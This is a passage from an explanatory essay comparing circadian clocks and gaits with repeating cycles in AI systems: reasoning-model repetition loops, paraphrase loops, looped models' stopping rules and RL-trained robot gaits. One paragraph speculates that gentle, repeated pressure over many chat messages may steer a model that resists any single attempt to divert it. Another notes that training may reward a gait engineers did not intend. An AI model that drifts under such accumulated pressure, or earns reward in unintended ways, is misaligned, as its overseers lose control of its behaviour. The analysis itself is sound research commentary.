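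At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a version with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%. OpenThinker-3, a small model that learned from a larger model's answers, looped in 30% of its own, compared with 4% for the larger model. OpenThinker-3 looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

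Pipis and colleagues infer that a major cause is imperfect learning. Suppose that a teacher model takes a step forward with probability 1 − p and restates something it already knows with probability p. The student can't tell which of n possible steps forward is the right one, so it divides the probability among them:

probability of each step forward = (1 − p)/n

probability of restating = p

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives each step forward a probability of 0.14 and restating a probability of 0.3. A student that always takes the most probable option will restate the same fact forever, although its teacher would move forward 70% of the time. Choosing at random gets the student out of the loop but doesn't correct the underlying error. If every wrong choice led back to the same point, the student would need about seven attempts on average to find the right step, while the teacher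 would need 1.4. This fits the finding that small models at high temperatures rarely loop but still write much longer answers than their teachers.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long division and logical paradoxes. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62% of them and on about 7% of problems from a recent mathematics contest. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of the 700 when they used extended reasoning. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

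The team also examined a model with 14 billion parameters. They took one internal state per sentence and sorted these states into 200 groups. The states began to cycle through the same few groups while the sentences still differed in wording, before the model started repeating itself word for word.

A repetition loop resembles a body clock less closely than a paraphrase loop does. In the paraphrase experiment, the model normally received only the latest version, so the system could return to nearly the same state. A reasoning model's input also includes the text it has already written, which keeps growing. Pipis and colleagues note that the model's confidence in the repetition increases as the copies accumulate. The loop therefore becomes harder to leave the longer it runs, whereas the state of a free-running clock does not record how many cycles it has completed.

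### Gaits that robots learn

A learned robot gait is a repeated cycle that engineers want. They often train a legged robot's controller by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, usually in simulation, and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The reward typically favours walking at a commanded speed and penalises falls and wasted effort. Training often includes random shoves, so controllers that recover from them receive more reward. Some controllers receive a clock signal that sets the rhythm of the steps. In others, the rhythm emerges from the interaction of the controller, the body and the ground, as it does in animals.

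The comparisons with robots below rely on this general design, not on experiments with a particular robot. They are predictions.

Circadian clocks, nerve circuits and walking suggest five things to look for in AI systems that settle into a repeated cycle. Some follow from mathematics that applies to any system with such a cycle, and others are only analogies.

### A test for a single end state can miss a cycle

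A paraphrase loop keeps changing the text in every round even when its future is already fairly predictable, so waiting for the changes to stop would not reveal that the system has settled. Checking only every second round would make the text look unchanged and wrongly suggest that it was finished. Looking for repeated text can also detect a cycle too late, since Duan and colleagues found one in the internal states before any sentence recurred.

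Solving for the end state has a different weakness. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) presents looped models that use a solver to search directly for a fixed point, a state that another pass would leave unchanged, instead of just running until they settle. A self-sustained oscillator also has a fixed point, the singularity at the centre of its cycle, but never comes to rest there. Finding a fixed point therefore doesn't show that the loop would reach it without the solver. This may seldom matter for the models in *Solve the Loop*, because training moves their first guess close to the fixed point. It matters more for anyone who uses a solver to predict what an ordinary looped model will do.

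Park and Rusch provide the most direct test of the suggestion. Their model, QRR, lets the state of each token rotate without affecting the answer, and its stopping rule ignores this rotation. On hard sudoku puzzles, QRR typically stopped after 27 steps, and 0.1% of its answers were wrong when it stopped. FPRM, which stops only when the state itself stops changing, took 122 steps and was wrong 8.9% of the time. The two models differ in other ways too, so these gaps can't be attributed entirely to the stopping rule. But a variant of QRR that allowed only one rotation, shared by all tokens, solved 91.3% of the puzzles and never stopped. Its tokens kept rotating separately after the answer had settled.

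The analogy with the body clock fails because the angle of rotation in a body clock represents the time of day, which the rest of the organism uses. QRR's designers made sure that its angle carries no information about the answer, so ignoring it is safe.

### The effect of a disturbance can depend on its timing

None of these AI experiments measured a phase response curve, which shows how a stimulus shifts a clock depending on when it arrives. In mice, for example, the same light pulse delays the clock early in the night and advances it late in the night.

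Park and Rusch came closest when they found that suppressing FPRM's alternation mattered early in a calculation but not late. However, "early" and "late" refer to progress towards an answer, not position within a cycle. A closer biological comparison would be an injury that does more harm to a young animal than to an adult.

Wang and colleagues edited the text after every round, so their results average over both halves of the cycle. Editing only the odd rounds in one run and only the even rounds in another would separate the two halves. One of the two wordings might well be easier to dislodge than the other. The curve would have only two points, because a two-step cycle has only two phases.

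Huginn's orbits would be a better subject for a phase-resetting test, since an orbit can have many phases. Researchers could nudge the state by the same amount at different points of the orbit and measure how far each nudge advanced or delayed it. It is not known whether the orbits would show type 1 resetting, type 0 resetting, or neither.

A disturbance can't advance or delay the cycle that Blayney and colleagues traced through the layers, because the program runs the layers in a fixed order, whatever state they are in. A disturbance after the second layer could still have a different effect from one after the fourth.

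### Form can recover while timing does not

A free-running clock's timing errors last because nothing in its equations refers to the time of day. The same reasoning applies to any AI system whose next state depends only on its present one, but a cycle made of separate steps behaves a little differently. This simple rule alternates between 1 and −1:

next x = −1.5x + 0.5x³

Suppose that x is 1 when a push moves it to 0.5 in one copy of the system and to −0.5 in another.

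| Steps after the push | Undisturbed | Pushed to 0.5 | Pushed to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Both copies return to their full amplitude within four steps. The one that received the smaller push is also back in step with the undisturbed copy, but the other stays one step out. Small errors in a stable two-step cycle disappear completely and large ones can shift its timing by a whole step, whereas in a body clock even a slight push along the loop leaves a slight permanent error.

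A lasting delay would be easy to look for in a paraphrase loop. At round 8, one could give the model the text from round 7 again, then compare the later rounds with those of an undisturbed copy. If the model always paraphrased a given text the same way, the disturbed sequence would stay one round behind. If its word choice were partly random, either sequence could also shift in timing on its own. Wang and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and their periodicity score couldn't reveal the delay because it compares each sequence only with itself.

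The meaning of the text is probably vulnerable in the same way. If an edit changed "51 senators" to "41 senators", the model's input in the next round would contain only the altered sentence. The model might restore its usual wording but keep the wrong number. Unless it had learned the correct figure, the error would last until someone compared the text with the original. Reimann and Bruijn's model walker lost its position in the room for the same reason.

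QRR is more like a free-running clock. Park and Rusch prove that a small disturbance that only rotates a token's state neither grows nor fades from one pass to the next, and does not affect the part of the state that determines the answer. A clock has the same neutral direction along its loop, so a shift in its timing also persists. The rotation is harmless in QRR because no other part of the system uses the angle.

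After a stumble, a robot whose controller receives a clock signal can get back into step with that signal, while one whose controller produces its own rhythm should recover its gait but stay behind its original timing. The delay matters only if the robot has to coordinate with something else, such as a second robot carrying the other end of a load.

### A weak repeated signal may succeed where a single shock fails

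Twelve minutes of correction a day can keep a circadian clock with a period of 24.2 hours in step with the sun, yet the same clock soon returns to its normal amplitude after a much stronger pulse. By analogy, gentle, repeated pressure might steer an AI system that withstands any single attempt to divert it.

Whether that works depends on how much of each push survives until the next. Suppose that a fraction k of any disturbance remains after each round, and that a signal adds a push of size h in the same direction every time. The total approaches

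h / (1 − k)

If a fraction k of each push's effect remains when the next push arrives, repeated pushes can have up to twice the effect of a single push when k is 0.5, and up to ten times the effect when k is 0.9. If k is 1, the total grows without limit. This is true of the phase of a free-running clock, so small daily shifts can add up. The clock's amplitude recovers, so small pushes to it do not add up in the same way. Some properties of a system can therefore be easier to steer than others, and a test with single shocks won't necessarily reveal the difference.

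An experiment by Blayney and colleagues bears on the case where k is 1. They trained small looped models in which a single number, ρ, set how much of the state the simplest part of the loop carried over from one pass to the next. The models made at most 16 passes during training. With ρ at 0.25, a model remained stable for up to 128 passes. With ρ at 1, its internal state kept growing, and its predictions got worse beyond the number of passes used in training. The contributions of successive passes evidently accumulated, but they came from the model's ordinary calculations, not from a weak outside signal meant to steer it.

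Huginn largely forgets its random starting state, but it receives the input again on every pass, and the input determines where it ends up. In Blayney and colleagues' tests of untrained models, none of the designs was stable without this repeated input, and most were stable with it. The input is the question the model has to answer, so again the signal isn't weak. The input also has no rhythm of its own, so the model doesn't entrain to it as a clock entrains to daylight.

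The edits in the paraphrase experiment were weak and repeated, but they were random, so they had no consistent direction. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would replace one particular word with the same alternative after every round and compare the result with that of one large edit.

Extending this to conversations with a chatbot is only an analogy. A user who nudges a model over 50 messages may well get further than one who makes a single demand, but the earlier messages usually remain in the text the model reads. Their influence could build up for that reason alone, without an oscillator or a phase-dependent response.

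### Robustness alone does not show a goal

The paraphrase loop passes the behavioural test for goal-directedness about as well as some of the biological rhythms do. Many starting texts lead to an alternation between two sentences, which persists through edits, new prompts and even a change of model. An observer who saw only this behaviour might say that the system was trying to maintain the alternation.

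Training rewarded the models for predicting text and following instructions, not for repeating themselves, and the cycle seems to be a by-product of favouring a few probable wordings. It also works against a plausible purpose of repeated paraphrasing, which is to produce variety. When Wang and colleagues used paraphrases as extra training data for a program that sorts news articles by topic, its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 83.8% with the most predictable paraphrases and to 84.4% with the least predictable ones. The difference is small but consistent with the cycle being a defect.

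A repetition loop in a reasoning model is an even clearer case of a stable pattern that defeats the purpose of the system. Pipis and colleagues took the text that OpenThinker-3 had written just before it got stuck and had its teacher model continue from there. The teacher made progress on the problem without looping, so the text didn't force a loop, and the loop depended on the student's own tendencies. The experiment doesn't show that the teacher could have escaped a loop that was already well established.

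A robot's gait can more plausibly be said to have a goal, because training favoured it for what it achieves. As with a selected function in biology, this gives a standard for judging failure. A robot that settles into a stable limp at half the commanded speed is walking badly, even if it recovers well from shoves. The analogy with natural selection is imperfect, since engineers choose the reward in advance and the controller may earn it in a way they didn't intend. Training could, for example, select a strange hopping gait that nobody wanted.

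A language model that repeatedly paraphrases its own output can settle into alternating between two sentences, and this cycle is easy to change. A different starting text leads to a different pair of sentences, and requiring each version to differ from the last two produces a three-step cycle. The second change is more informative because it supports the idea that the cycle is the easiest way for the model to follow the instruction. It provides no evidence that any part of the system detects departures from the cycle and corrects them.

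Giving a walking robot a false speed measurement can help show whether it regulates its speed or merely falls back into a stable gait. If its sensors gave too low a reading when its speed was correct, and it sped up, then it would be regulating its speed. Commanding a different speed is a weaker test. A well-trained controller should move to a new steady gait and return to it after a shove, but a pendulum clock would pass a similar test.

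Changing how much energy different gaits use would test whether a walker adjusts its gait to save energy. People in the knee-brace experiment shifted to a step rate that used less energy, but a robot whose training has finished may well keep its old one, even if the reward originally penalised wasted energy. Training used the reward to shape the controller, but the controller need not measure or represent that reward. If engineers retrained the robot under the new conditions, its gait would probably change, but that would be evidence about what training optimises for, not about what the robot does as it walks.
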